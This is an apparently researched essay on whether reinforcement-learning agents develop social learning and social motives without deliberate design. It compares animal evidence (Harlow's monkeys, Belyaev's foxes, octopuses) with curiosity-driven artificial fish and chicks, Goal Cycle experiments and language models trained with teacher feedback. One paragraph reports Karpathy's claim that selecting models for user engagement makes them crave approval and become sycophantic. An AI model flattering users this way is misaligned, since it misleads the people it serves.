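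She also finds that social learning comes in the same three varieties as learning alone.

- **Learning about one thing.** A monkey that has seen another handle an object is more likely to touch that object itself.
- **Learning that two things go together.** A monkey that sees another react fearfully to a snake then avoids snakes.
- **Learning what an action does.** A visitor sees the host close a cupboard with one foot and starts doing the same.

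The second kind also occurs in damselfly larvae, which learn to avoid pike after smelling pike and injured damselflies together. The larvae seem unlikely to have a special mechanism for understanding one another.

On this account, social learning is social because of the input to the learning mechanism. Both evolution and individual experience can tune an animal's perception, attention and motivation to other animals, so that it looks at them more and cares more about what they do. The review *Animal social learning* (2016) also reports that researchers increasingly doubt the older assumption that social learning relies on specialised processes.

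Some comparisons between species still suggest that social learning is a special adaptation. Künstner describes an experiment with pinyon jays, which live in large flocks, and Clark's nutcrackers, which are less social. The two species did equally well when learning alone, but the jays were better at learning from others. Heyes could reply that the jays simply pay more attention to other birds. Bennett Galef, an expert on social learning, says in the Science News article *Tortoise see, tortoise do* that the ability might differ in interesting ways between social and non-social species.

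Heyes's argument gives some support to the idea that social learning can arise in RL without design, but it doesn't establish that reward alone is enough. The monkey learns about snakes without touching one or receiving any reward, so its general-purpose learning includes learning to predict events whether or not they bring reward. The simplest RL lacks this ability. The closest counterpart in RL is an auxiliary loss like the one Ndousse and colleagues added.

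The other difficulty is attention, because an RL agent that never looks at its neighbours cannot learn from them, however good its learning rule is. Jays evolved to watch each other. An artificial agent might learn to do this from experience, if watching others happened to increase its reward early in training and it then watched them more. Otherwise, the developer has to make others worth watching.

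### Where the wish for company comes from

An animal can learn from another without liking it. A tortoise can learn to get round a fence by watching a demonstrator, even if it only wants the melon. Social motives therefore need separate evidence.

Edsinger and Dölen reported in 2018 that MDMA (ecstasy) makes octopuses more sociable, as it does people. They put each octopus in the middle chamber of a three-chamber tank, with an object in one side chamber and a male octopus in a perforated plastic container in the other. After a dose of MDMA, the animals spent more time on the side with the other octopus, and the researchers described more bodily contact. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago, so the result would suggest that some of the brain chemistry behind social motives is very old, and that even solitary animals have it in some form.

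The study's main experiment had only four octopuses, and Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019), in *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior*, found serious faults in it. No octopus received a placebo, so any change between the two trials could have come from repeating the test. Three of the four had already been through an earlier experiment in the same tank, and by the last trial they might have learned that a caged octopus was no threat. The researchers also used one set of measurements for these three twice, as a result in the first experiment and as the baseline in the second, without saying so in the paper. Octopuses also explore ordinary objects with their arms and undersides, so the contact may not have been friendly. Dölen herself called the findings preliminary, according to Neuroscience News' *Octopuses Given Ecstasy Reveal Genetic Link to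 Evolution of Social Behaviors*. They are too weak to show that solitary animals have a hidden wish for company.

In mammals the evidence for inborn social motives is much better. Harry Harlow's experiments with infant rhesus monkeys, described in *The Nature of Love* (1958), tested whether babies become attached to their mothers because mothers supply food, as many psychologists believed. This explanation resembles learning from reward in RL. Harlow separated infants from their mothers and gave each one two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. For half the infants only the wire mother gave milk, but these infants still spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother and went to the wire one to feed. Their attachment came from an inborn attraction to something soft rather than from food, and in the wild that soft thing would almost always be a real mother.

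Experiments on voles suggest that a small change to the brain can add a social motive. Male meadow voles mate with many females and, unlike the closely related prairie vole, do not usually form lasting bonds. Lim and colleagues (2004) used a virus to increase the number of receptors for the hormone vasopressin in a reward area of the male meadow vole's brain. The treated males then preferred to stay close to the female they had mated with. The change was small, but it affected the part of the brain that determines what the animal finds rewarding, and the voles already had the rest of what a mammal needs for social behaviour.

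The best-known attempt to select for sociability began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes from fur farms. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and later led it, described the results in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The breeders tested how each young fox reacted to people and bred from only the tamest, roughly one male in 20 and one female in five. They did not train the foxes and strictly limited their contact with people, so that any change in behaviour would be inherited, not learned. By the sixth generation some pups were whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters. Such pups made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation, 35 per cent of the twentieth, and at least 70 per cent by the late 1990s.

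This partly supports the second half of premise 3. Ordinary farm foxes did not become eager for human company, but these foxes did because people selected for it. However, the breeders started with animals that already raised young and called to one another, and redirected those tendencies towards humans. Lord and colleagues (2020) traced the founding foxes to fur farms in Canada, where breeders had kept foxes for decades and may already have favoured calmer ones. The experiment therefore shows how quickly selection can strengthen a social motive, but not how hard it would be to produce one from nothing.

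Breeding foxes for tameness also improved a social skill that the breeders had never tested or selected for. Hare and colleagues (2005) hid food under one of two containers and pointed at the right one. Young foxes from the tame line followed the gesture as well as dog puppies did, and better than foxes from an unselected line. This is probably because foxes without fear of people pay attention to what people do, which fits Heyes's view that attention and motivation account for such differences. If the same held for AI, a developer who designed in a single social motive might get several social skills without further effort.

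### Training as a lifetime and as evolution

The implications of these findings for RL depend on whether a training run corresponds to an animal's lifetime or to the evolution that produced the animal's drives.

If training is like a lifetime, the reward function corresponds to the inborn drives, and the model should resemble an animal that has only the drives its developers specified. An agent rewarded for food could still learn by watching others, as the tortoises did, and could learn to outwit other agents. But it would not form attachments. In Harlow's experiment, it would have stayed with the wire mother because she supplied the milk. On this reading, the broad claim fails for learning from others and acting strategically towards them, at least when other agents are around and the learner can make use of them, but the narrow claim about caring holds.

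If training is like evolution, the reward corresponds to reproductive success, and training may create drives inside the model. Monkeys evolved to enjoy softness because infants that clung to soft things survived more often. Training might similarly produce an agent that seeks company for its own sake, even though its reward depends only on food.

Such a drive helps an agent when judging each case would lose more reward than the occasional wasted trip. Suppose joining a companion usually leads to food, but one trip in 20 is wasted and loses the agent 2 units of reward. An agent that always joins loses an average of 0.1 units per trip. If stopping to judge whether a trip is worthwhile takes time that would have earned 0.3 units, the agent does better to join every time, and training will favour a general tendency to seek company. If half the trips are wasted, always joining loses 1 unit on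 average, and it is better to judge each case. The evolutionary reading therefore predicts social motives only where company is reliably useful, and something more like a solitary octopus where other agents mostly compete or attack. A large network may also be able to judge each case with almost no loss of reward, in which case a general liking for company would have little advantage.

Animals inherit their parents' genes but not what their parents learned, so each generation has to learn most things again. A monkey's genes could not hold a map of every fruit tree, but they could make it hungry and curious enough to find the trees itself. Drives are partly a solution to this problem. Reinforcement learning changes the network directly and keeps what is learned, so useful behaviour can be stored in the network with less need for general drives. This counts against expecting social motives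 to arise in a model just because they arose in animals.

The lifetime reading has the opposite weakness, because a newborn monkey already has a brain shaped by evolution, whereas an RL network trained from scratch starts with random connections. The network must learn much of what the monkey has at birth, including how to tell which parts of its surroundings are other agents. Experiments that compare newborn chicks and fish with artificial agents can test how much this difference matters.

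Even solitary animals have to meet to breed, which both readings also leave out. Developers can train a model without exposing it to other agents, so it could turn out less social than any animal.

Language models fit neither reading well. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, argues that it is a mistake to think of them as animals. In *The space of minds*, he describes animal intelligence as the product of a struggle to survive in a dangerous world. That struggle gave animals strong drives for status, dominance and reproduction, and made them devote much of their mental effort to bonds, alliances and rivalries with other animals. Language models are shaped mostly by imitating human text. RL then gives them a tendency to guess what task they are facing and how to collect the reward. Failing at one task does not kill a model, so its abilities can be much more uneven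 than an animal's.

If Karpathy is right, we can infer little about language models from premise 3, because the process that made animals social or solitary differs from the one that made the models. Belyaev's foxes may be a more useful comparison than animals in general. They already had social behaviour for the breeders to strengthen, and a model trained on human text also starts with a great deal of it. Whether RL then strengthens or weakens that behaviour depends on what developers reward.

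Karpathy also describes a kind of selection that resembles the breeding of the foxes. Companies test different versions of a model on many users and keep those that bring people back each day. As a result, he writes, the model "deeply craves an upvote from the average user", and it becomes sycophantic. A developer interested only in the number of users could easily choose models this way, so the choice would not count as design effort. If the model really did crave approval, approval would have become rewarding in itself. That would be a social motive and a counterexample to premise 4. But Karpathy gives no experiment to support his description, and training could make flattering answers more likely without giving the model a drive for approval.

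## Newborn animals and artificial agents raised in the same surroundings

If a newborn fish becomes social and a neural network does not, the cause could be what the fish inherited or how it was raised. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University tries to separate the two by raising animals and networks in the same surroundings.

### The controlled-rearing method

Chicks suit this method because they can walk on their first day and don't need a caregiver, according to *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. Researchers can therefore control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes the procedure. The researchers incubate the eggs in darkness and wear night-vision goggles while they carry the hatchlings to their chambers. Each chick lives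 alone in a white plastic box, 66 cm long and 42 cm wide, with a screen at either end. The only objects it sees are on these screens. Its food is grain, because a heap of grain has no fixed shape and so does not behave like an object. Cameras in the ceiling record where the chick goes.

The researchers then build a copy of the chamber, a "digital twin", in a video game engine. Inside it, they put an artificial agent with a simple body, a camera for an eye and a neural network for a brain. After training, the agent takes the same test as the animal, such as a choice between two objects.

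Ordinary comparisons of animals and AI don't control for experience. If a network has trained on millions of labelled photographs and a chick has seen one rotating shape, a difference in their abilities could come from how they learn or from what they have seen. Raising both in the same surroundings removes much of this ambiguity, but animals and agents still see different things because they choose where to go and look, and their bodies and senses differ.

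### Artificial fish

McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, copied two earlier experiments on zebrafish. In one, Hinz and de Polavieja found that young zebrafish start turning towards each other about a week after fertilisation and do so more strongly over the next two weeks.

McGraw and colleagues trained 20 artificial fish together in a virtual tank for two million time steps. Each fish saw through one forward-facing camera of 64 by 64 pixels. Its policy network had two layers for detecting visual patterns, followed by two layers of 128 units and an output layer that selected its movements. The fish were rewarded only for curiosity, not for finding food or being near another fish, and had no built-in rule for approaching one another. The researchers tried four versions of the curiosity reward.

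With all four, pairs of fish stayed closer together as training went on and became more likely to turn towards each other. To measure this attraction, the researchers used a formula from the zebrafish study. If a fish has N₁ companions on one side and N₂ on the other, the probability that it turns towards the N₁ side is:

P = pₛ × N₁ / (N₁ + N₂) + (1 − pₛ) × ½

pₛ is the share of time the fish spends responding to others. The rest of the time, it is equally likely to turn left or right. In real zebrafish, pₛ rose from 0.01 at six days to 0.47 at 24 days, and was 0.54 in adults. An adult with all its companions on the left would therefore turn left 77 per cent of the time. Every version of curiosity produced artificial fish with a pₛ at least as high as that of real adults.

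The similarity in development is weaker evidence than the similarity in the final behaviour. The researchers saved the networks at 20 equally spaced points in training and matched these to 20 days of a fish's life, but almost any gradually learned skill would produce a rising curve. The artificial fish also followed a slightly different rule, turning more often towards three companions than towards one, while the real fish showed no preference.

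In the other zebrafish experiment, Engeszer, Ryan and Parichy reared fish with companions of one of two colourings. Whatever their own colouring, the fish later preferred the familiar kind, spending about 62 per cent of their time near it. In the virtual version, four orange fish grew up together in one cup and four blue fish in another. The researchers then stopped all learning and placed each fish between an orange shoal and a blue one. Most spent nearly all their time near the familiar colour. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023), the fish spent an average of 85.9 per cent of their time near the familiar colour. Five of the eight exceeded 90 per cent and the other three scored between 55 and 63 per cent, although all eight had the same learning algorithm and the same kind of upbringing.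 When the researchers put all eight in one tank, the fish separated by colour.

McGraw and colleagues also raised some fish alone, and these showed little or no preference for either colour, so experience with companions mattered. When the researchers reduced the strength of the curiosity reward from 1 to 0.001, the fish generally formed no preference. This result is less informative, because curiosity was the only reward and the change left the fish with very little to learn from. A different reward might also have led them to group, and the researchers claim only that curiosity is sufficient.

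The artificial fish had only one goal, while real fish also have to eat and stay warm. The researchers suspect that this is why the artificial fish became more social than real ones.

### Artificial chicks

The laboratory had already found grouping in artificial agents modelled on newborn birds. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) trained ten of these agents together in a white virtual room, with a curiosity reward and a small penalty for moving. The researchers measured grouping by dividing the average distance to the nearest neighbour by the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random. The trained agents scored 0.22, on a scale where 1 means no grouping and values near 0 mean tight clusters.

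In a more realistic field with grass and trees, agents that had grown up together scored 0.40. Agents that had grown up alone scored 1.19 when tested as a group, slightly more spread out than chance would predict. Grouping also disappeared when the researchers reduced the curiosity reward to a tenth of its usual strength. This made the penalty for moving ten times larger relative to the curiosity reward, which may partly explain why the agents stopped grouping.

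Lee and colleagues then tested for imprinting, in which a young bird forms a lasting preference for something it sees early in life, normally its mother. They raised each agent alone with one object that moved around the room at random. In later tests, the agents spent more time near this object than near an object of a different colour or shape.

However, the agents match real chicks only partially. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) compared artificial agents with real chicks raised in matching chambers. Only some of the agents imprinted, unlike the chicks, and the researchers concluded that a large gap remained between the visual learning of chicks and machines. The laboratory's more recent chick research includes *Computational origins of shape perception*, which examines how animals see objects and does not test social preferences.

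### How curiosity leads to grouping

Rewarding an agent for finding the unpredictable makes it stay with familiar companions, which may seem odd. The explanation depends on the agent's two networks, which have opposite training objectives. A world model learns to predict what the agent will see next, and a policy is rewarded whenever that prediction is wrong.

1. At first the world model predicts everything badly, so the agent gets a reward wherever it looks.
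2. As the world model improves, companions stay surprising for longer than the walls do.
3. The policy learns to turn towards companions and follow them, since this keeps them in view.
4. The companions learn the same thing, so the agents form a group.
5. Learning stops, and the agents keep the habit of approaching whatever looks like their companions.

Suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step for looking at a wall and 0.5 for looking at a companion. If it faces the wall for 100 steps, it collects 10. If it spends ten steps reaching a companion, still earning 0.1 per step, and watches it for the other 90, it collects 46. No part of this reward refers to companions. But if the agent keeps learning until it predicts its companion perfectly, the 0.5 falls towards zero and the agent earns more by looking elsewhere. Lee and colleagues accept that learning has to stop for a lasting preference to form,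 as it does in animals that imprint only during a short period after hatching.

The fish study used four versions of curiosity. In the standard version, the world model must also infer which action the agent took from the views before and after it. This directs the agent's curiosity towards things its own movements can affect. Another version rewards unfamiliar views, whether or not the agent could have predicted them. A companion provides many unfamiliar views because it looks different from every angle and distance. Both versions led to grouping, so the effect does not depend on one exact formula.

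In *Solving the origins of knowledge*, Justin Wood writes that a young fish stays close to its neighbours because this makes their movements easier to predict and so reduces surprise. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the design used here, in which the world model was trained to reduce surprise, but the policy that controls where the fish swims was rewarded for surprise. A policy that minimised surprise could do very well by keeping the fish facing a blank wall.

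### Whether companions matter as agents

These experiments are good evidence that group patterns, such as grouping, can arise without a social reward. It is less clear that the behaviour is social in the demanding sense, which requires it to depend on other agents as agents. The artificial chicks imprinted on an object that moved at random and never responded to them, so imprinting can occur with an object that moves somewhat as a companion would. Neither preference test for the artificial fish offered a choice between a fish and a moving object of the same colour.

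Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (*Wanting to be Understood*, 2025) tested this distinction more directly at Google DeepMind. Two agents moved around a circle and could sense only whether they were touching something. Each could meet the other agent, a fixed object, or the other agent's "shadow", which copied that agent's movements a fixed distance away. When the two agents met, both sensed the contact. When one touched a shadow, the agent casting it sensed nothing, so the shadow moved exactly as the other agent did but could not respond to touch.

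The agents developed no overall preference for each other when curiosity was their only reward. Fernando and colleagues explain that an agent can always find situations in which its predictions fail, so it doesn't need a partner to surprise it. They then replaced the curiosity reward with rewards for imitating and being imitated, or for influencing the other agent and being influenced by it. These agents spent far more time in contact with each other than with the shadow or the object. A reward for influencing the other agent was enough by itself to produce this preference, but all of these rewards are social, so they count as design effort.

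This does not contradict the fish results, because the experiments were set up differently. The agents on the circle could not see each other from a distance, and their curiosity reward was largest when a confident prediction turned out wrong. They also strongly preferred each other for a short period early in training, and might have kept that preference if learning had stopped then. The result of this kind of experiment may therefore depend on when the researchers end it.

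Real chicks are sometimes sensitive to whether a companion responds. Loconsole and Regolin, in *Here I am, why don't you answer me?*, let four-day-old chicks choose between a familiar chick and an unfamiliar one. The chicks preferred the familiar one, even if clear glass had kept the two from touching. They had no preference if the glass had been one-way and the companion could not see them. Chicks also imprint on plastic cylinders and shapes on a screen, so a response is not always necessary. A comparable test would raise an artificial fish among recordings of other fish. If it still preferred the familiar colour, the preference would not depend on interaction.

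The experiments also do not establish a social motive. The fish received rewards for surprise during training, and in the preference tests they received no reward and followed a fixed policy. Their lasting tendency to approach companions does resemble the drive that training might create if it works like evolution. Researchers could test whether it is more than a habit triggered by a colour by measuring how much an agent would give up for company.

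### What the researchers had designed in

A curiosity reward would not usually count as design effort, and McGraw and colleagues used a ready-made one in their 2023 experiment. Stopping learning after training would not usually count either, since it is common practice in machine learning, but the researchers also did it to imitate an animal's sensitive period.

The surroundings are a more serious concern, because the researchers raised the agents with companions, and nothing else moved in the white tank or the white room. But artificial fish also grouped in a virtual ocean with shadows, drifting particles and shifting light, so grouping did not require an empty tank. The agents' lack of any other goal may matter more. Developers who use curiosity usually add it to a task reward, and an agent with a task may have little reason to follow its neighbours.

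The agent's body is also part of the design. The artificial fish mostly swam one behind another, while real fish also swam side by side. McGraw and colleagues suggest that both were keeping companions in view, and that the artificial fish lined up because their only eye faced forwards. In a conference talk, Samantha Wood (2026) said the laboratory's wider finding was that abilities emerge when general-purpose networks are combined with specialised bodies.

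McGraw and colleagues also conclude that once evolution had produced general mechanisms for learning, it did not need special ones for social behaviour. If they are right, grouping, at least, did not have to be selected for. Their simulations show only that grouping could have arisen this way. Curiosity also doesn't explain why some flexible, exploratory animals, such as octopuses, live mostly alone. Evolution may still have determined which species live in groups by changing how long the sensitive period lasts, whether siblings grow up together, or how strongly hunger and fear compete with curiosity.

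All of these networks are small. McGraw and colleagues describe training as adjusting thousands of connections, while large language models have billions. Lee and colleagues varied the number of visual layers from two to 15 and found grouping throughout, so size made little difference within that range. The effect of a much larger increase is hard to predict. An agent with a larger world model might learn to predict its companions and lose interest in them, but companions with larger networks might behave in more complicated ways and stay interesting for longer.

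## Learning from other agents

The artificial fish stayed near their shoals, but nothing suggests that they learned a skill from them. In experiments by Ndousse and colleagues, standard RL agents mostly failed to learn from the experts around them, which is the clearest evidence that social learning has to be designed in.

### Why a demonstration can teach nothing

The cause is clearest in the key-and-door task, where the only reward comes at the goal. Keys are plentiful and the door closes behind whoever goes through, so a novice can gain only information from an expert.

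Many RL algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which change the network after each batch of experience in the direction

∇J = Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Rₜ

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the agent's action at step t, and ∇log π is the change to the network that would make this action more likely. Rₜ is the discounted reward after step t. If the novice never reaches the goal, Rₜ is zero at every step, so the sum is zero and the network does not change.

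Q-learning, the other main family of methods, has a similar problem. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received and the second term is the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, s′. A new network starts with small random estimates, and for a while these can teach it something about which situations follow which. But as long as no reward arrives, training pushes every estimate towards zero. When the novice then sees the door open, the target is 0 + γ × 0 = 0. The network already predicts zero, so it has nothing to correct.

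A single reward changes this. Suppose the novice happens to go through the door and reach the goal, and γ is 0.9. The policy gradient now gives its last action a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one nine steps before the last about 0.39. If the novice happened to be following the expert at the time, it becomes more likely to follow when it next sees the expert. In Q-learning, the step into the goal acquires a value of 1, the step before it 0.9, and so on back to the open door, so recognising the open door now helps the novice predict reward.

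The difficulty is therefore the wait for a first success. If random behaviour reaches the goal once in 10,000 episodes, the agent will usually see thousands of demonstrations before one can help it learn. This supports the amended form of premise 2, that copying may increase reward without the agent ever learning in training that it does.

### What it took in Goal Cycle

In Goal Cycle, an agent scores 1 for the first tile it touches and 1 for each further tile in the right order, and loses 1.5 for a wrong one. With three tiles there are two possible orders, so a guess at the second tile is right half the time and loses 0.25 points on average. A skilled agent accepts this risk because once it knows the order, it can repeat it for the rest of the episode, but a beginner that cannot yet use what it learns only loses points.

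Novices trained with the standard algorithm all learned to touch one tile and stop. Unlike in the key-and-door problem, they did receive rewards, and the penalties probably taught them to stop. Once they had learned this, they received no reward after the first tile, so Rₜ was zero for the rest of the episode, when the experts were showing the order of the tiles. The zero-gradient argument therefore explains why this behaviour persisted better than how it began.

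The main remedy was the auxiliary loss for predicting the next observation, which does not depend on reward. In most runs, novices trained with this loss beside experts ended up scoring higher than the experts. They waited while an expert tried the tiles and incurred the penalties, then followed it. Some runs failed completely, however. Agents trained alone with the same loss never got past the first tile, so prediction was not enough without experts. A simpler loss for reproducing the current observation also helped, though less, so the novices benefited from representing what was in front of them even without predicting what an expert would do.

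Copying also had to bring more reward than exploring. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty, a guess gained half a point on average, and the agents worked out the order themselves instead of learning to rely on the experts. The experts' skill also mattered. When the experts were imperfect, the novices still did better than agents trained alone, but they outperformed the experts in only one run in five.

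An agent's colour was a visible cue of its success, shifting from red to blue as the agent collected rewards and returning to red after a penalty. Ndousse and colleagues leave the study of learning without such cues to future work.

What the novices had learned also helped them in new environments. Without further training, Ndousse and colleagues moved them to a game with four tiles, which has six possible orders, and to two larger worlds where walls hid a single goal. Each environment had new experts, and the novices did better than agents that had trained alone and agents that had learned to imitate recorded expert moves. The original three-tile experts repeatedly went to the wrong tiles in the four-tile game and finished with large negative scores.

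After about 500,000 episodes with experts always present, one novice had become dependent on them and no longer explored when it was alone. Ndousse and colleagues then changed its training so that it was alone in three quarters of the episodes. It could still learn from experts, and on its own it did better than agents that had always trained alone.

| Ingredient | Where it enters | Would a developer with no interest in sociality choose it? |
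|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next observation | Learner | Quite possibly, to cope with rare rewards |
| A penalty for wrong tiles | Reward | Quite possibly, since many real mistakes are costly |
| Experts within view | Surroundings | Sometimes, for example if a robot works among people |
| Colours that show success | Surroundings | Unlikely |
| A mix of solo and shared episodes | Surroundings | It could happen by accident, as experts come and go |

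Most of these ingredients could appear in a project with no social purpose, but they are less likely to all appear together. The result therefore supports the claim as a description of what usually happens, but does not show that social learning appears only when someone aims for it.

### When ordinary training is enough

Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, obtained social learning from a standard algorithm with no auxiliary loss. A learner shared two rooms with a teacher. The goal was in a different one of the eight corners each time, and the teacher always knew where it was. The learner was rewarded only for reaching the goal, and the teacher had no effect on that reward.

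In Borsa and colleagues' experiments, the teacher made no difference when the learner could see the goal. When the goal was hidden, the learner at first did no better with a teacher than alone, but later did much better. A lone learner has to try the corners in turn and finds the goal at the fourth or fifth on average, whereas one that watches the teacher can go straight there.

This fits the derivation, because a wrong corner wastes time but carries no penalty, so the learner reaches the goal fairly often by itself. It gets rewards early and can then learn the link between the teacher's movements and a quicker reward.

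In a version where the learner could see only its immediate surroundings, it learned to look for the teacher, get close and follow. This also worked, without further training, in a nine-room building larger than any it had trained in. But when the researchers removed the teacher, the learner stayed in its starting room and waited, because it had not learned the layout. They solved this by hiding the teacher in a quarter of cases, then half, then three quarters, then all.

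*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a preprint from DeepMind, includes a short proof of why hidden information matters. Suppose an agent can see everything that determines its reward, the expert cannot affect that reward, and the agent stores a separate value for every possible situation. The expert's behaviour then adds nothing to what the agent can already see, so the agent cannot learn to use it through RL. Neural networks don't store separate values, so the proof does not strictly cover them, but Borsa and colleagues found the same result in a network when the goal was visible. Making the network larger would not change this. If anything, a model that can work out more for itself gains less from watching others, unless they have information it cannot get itself.

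The result that best supports the view that social behaviour emerges without deliberate design comes from Seungwoong Ha and Hawoong Jeong's *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*. Each of 100 agents holds a string of 15 zeros and ones, and a hidden rule gives every string a payoff between 0 and 100. The effect of changing one digit depends on several of the others, so an agent that improves its string one digit at a time often reaches a string that no single change can improve, even though better strings exist. At each of 200 steps, an agent sees the strings and payoffs of three others, chosen at random, and proposes a new string. The program keeps the new string only if its payoff is higher. Agents receive reward for their own payoff and none for copying.

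The agents' shared policy went through four stages.

1. At first it produced random strings, whatever the other agents had.
2. After about 1,500 rounds of training, it copied the most common string in view.
3. After about 2,500 rounds, it copied the string with the highest payoff.
4. After 3,000 rounds, it began to compare that payoff with the agent's own. It copied if the other agent was doing better and otherwise searched at random.

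The final policy averaged 83.03, against 77.54 for the best of twelve hand-written strategies. Ha and Jeong describe the last stage as long-term cooperation, because an agent that searches may find something that others can copy. But an agent needs no concern for others to search, because it gains nothing by copying when it already has the best string in view, and it can later copy whatever the others find.

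Ha and Jeong's agents learned to copy from payoff alone, largely because of what they could observe. Each agent saw exactly what the others had chosen and how well it had worked, so copying a string just meant repeating part of the input. A novice in Goal Cycle sees a coloured figure moving about in part of the world and has to translate what it sees into its own movements. Ha and Jeong's agents also received payoffs at every step, so they never had to wait for a first success, and a bad proposal did no lasting damage.

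The inputs also included each string's rank by payoff and how common it was. These sped up learning but were not essential, and without the ranks the agents still reached a similar policy, though it took much longer. The important choice was to show the agents one another's solutions and scores. Someone with no interest in social behaviour could easily make that choice, for example by giving a group of programs a shared leaderboard to reduce wasted effort.

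Other ordinary choices prevented social learning altogether. When the hidden rule was always the same, the network memorised the best string and ignored the neighbours. When the rule was much more irregular, copying had not appeared after almost 4,500 rounds, although it did appear if training began with an easier rule. When Ha and Jeong rewarded each agent with the group's average payoff, the agents learned no social strategy, probably because an agent's own success then has little effect on its reward. If an agent gains 50 points by copying, the average over 100 agents rises by only half a point.

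None of these agents had a built-in way to work out what another agent believes or wants. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) examines how much agents can learn without one. Its simulated agents search a grid world for rewards and watch an expert, but they respond only to simple cues, in ways closer to imitation or to being drawn to a place because another agent is there. They still learn which places are valuable and how one place leads to another, and this helps them in new conditions. The result agrees with Heyes's view that animals learn from others with general-purpose mechanisms. It does less to explain why an agent would start attending to an expert, which was the obstacle in Goal Cycle.

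### Remembering a demonstration

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents to follow a guide along a route and then repeat it alone. They rebuilt Goal Cycle in three dimensions, with hills and obstacles, and generated a new world and a new order of goals for each episode. Following the order backwards also counts as correct, but with five goals an agent still has only a one-in-twelve chance of guessing a correct order.

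They scored the agents on worlds that they had kept out of training, using

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ (A_half − A_solo) / E

E is the expert's score. A_full is the agent's score with the expert present throughout, A_half its score when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo its score alone. Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 alone. An agent that can only follow the expert scores 20 with the expert present throughout and 10 when the expert leaves halfway, so its CT is 0.75. An agent that also remembers what the expert did scores 20 in both cases and has a CT of 1. An agent that doesn't use the expert has a CT of about zero, however skilled it is.

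During training in a simple world with four goals, CT rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the expert, then approached 1 as it learned to remember. CT then fell back towards zero while the agent's score kept rising. By the end, the agent could test possible orders of the goals on its own and use the correct one more efficiently than the expert did. An agent trained without experts never learned to do this. Social learning was a temporary stage in acquiring an individual skill, so a test at the end of training might not have detected that the agent had ever depended on an expert.

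The researchers then removed one ingredient at a time.

- **Expert:** without one, the agent learned to avoid the goals altogether.
- **Memory:** without it, the agent scored zero.
- **Attention loss:** this is an auxiliary loss for predicting where the other player is. Without it, the agent treated the expert as background noise and also scored zero.
- **Expert dropout:** this means that the expert comes and goes during training. Without it, the agent could follow but could not carry on alone.
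- **Gradually harder worlds:** the agent needed these only to cope with complex terrain.

The attention loss is a much clearer case of deliberate design than the prediction loss of Ndousse and colleagues. It refers directly to other players, and training with it requires their true positions, which the agent cannot sense. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently powerful learning algorithm, or a simple enough environment, might make it unnecessary. If so, larger models might not need it, but the researchers did not test that.

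The fully trained agent copied the expert. Each game had two equally good solutions, the correct order forwards or backwards. In 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. The agent also copied experts that demonstrated a wrong order, and it kept repeating the mistake after they had gone. It had met only near-perfect experts in training, so it had never needed to tell good experts from bad ones.

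These methods may not work in other environments. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) describes new agents that trained beside experts in a more open-ended world, where the experts averaged about 16 achievements per episode. Seeing the experts did not help the new agents. Their transmission scores were slightly below zero, though within the margin of error of zero, with or without an auxiliary loss modelled on that of Ndousse and colleagues. The researchers then checked whether the agents were in view of each other often enough for copying to occur.

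### Language models that learn from feedback

The networks in the Goal Cycle experiments had about 670,000 parameters, and Ndousse and colleagues found no significant difference with one about half that size. Language models are many thousands of times larger. Their training data also includes many exchanges in which one person corrects or teaches another, so one might expect them to learn from others without further help.

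Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, found that models learn from other agents only up to a point. Their main model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, solved 92.0 per cent of a set of maths problems when it received each problem whole, but only 62.7 per cent when a simulated user revealed the same information a piece at a time. Ordinary RL, in which the model practised alone and was rewarded for a correct answer in one attempt, raised its score on whole problems to 94.4 per cent but its score on problems revealed in pieces only to 63.7 per cent.

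Their alternative, social meta-learning, turns each problem into a conversation. A "student" model tries to solve it, and a "teacher" model that has the correct answer comments on the attempt. The student can then try again, for up to four turns. It gets a reward only if it reaches a correct solution, with no separate reward for listening or being polite. The teacher can be a frozen copy of the same model because its advantage comes from having the answer. Using a stronger teacher in training made little difference.

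The teacher also helps with a version of the zero-gradient problem. The training algorithm produces eight attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. If the teacher's hints help one attempt succeed, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful conversation then has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4 (ignoring the small discount for longer conversations). Training then makes the student more likely to use hints the way it did in that conversation. In Goal Cycle, the novices needed an auxiliary loss because watching an expert brought no reward, whereas here the student can use help to earn a reward within the same conversation.

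After this training, the model solved 69.9 per cent of the problems that arrived in pieces, although its training problems had all been complete from the start. Training only on maths also helped it learn more from feedback on programming, and vice versa. To rule out the extra text generated in conversations as the explanation, Cook and colleagues gave ordinary RL 32 attempts per problem instead of eight. The resulting model did as well on the first turn but fell behind in later turns. The model trained in conversations still solved about 24 percentage points fewer problems when the information came in pieces than when it came all at once.

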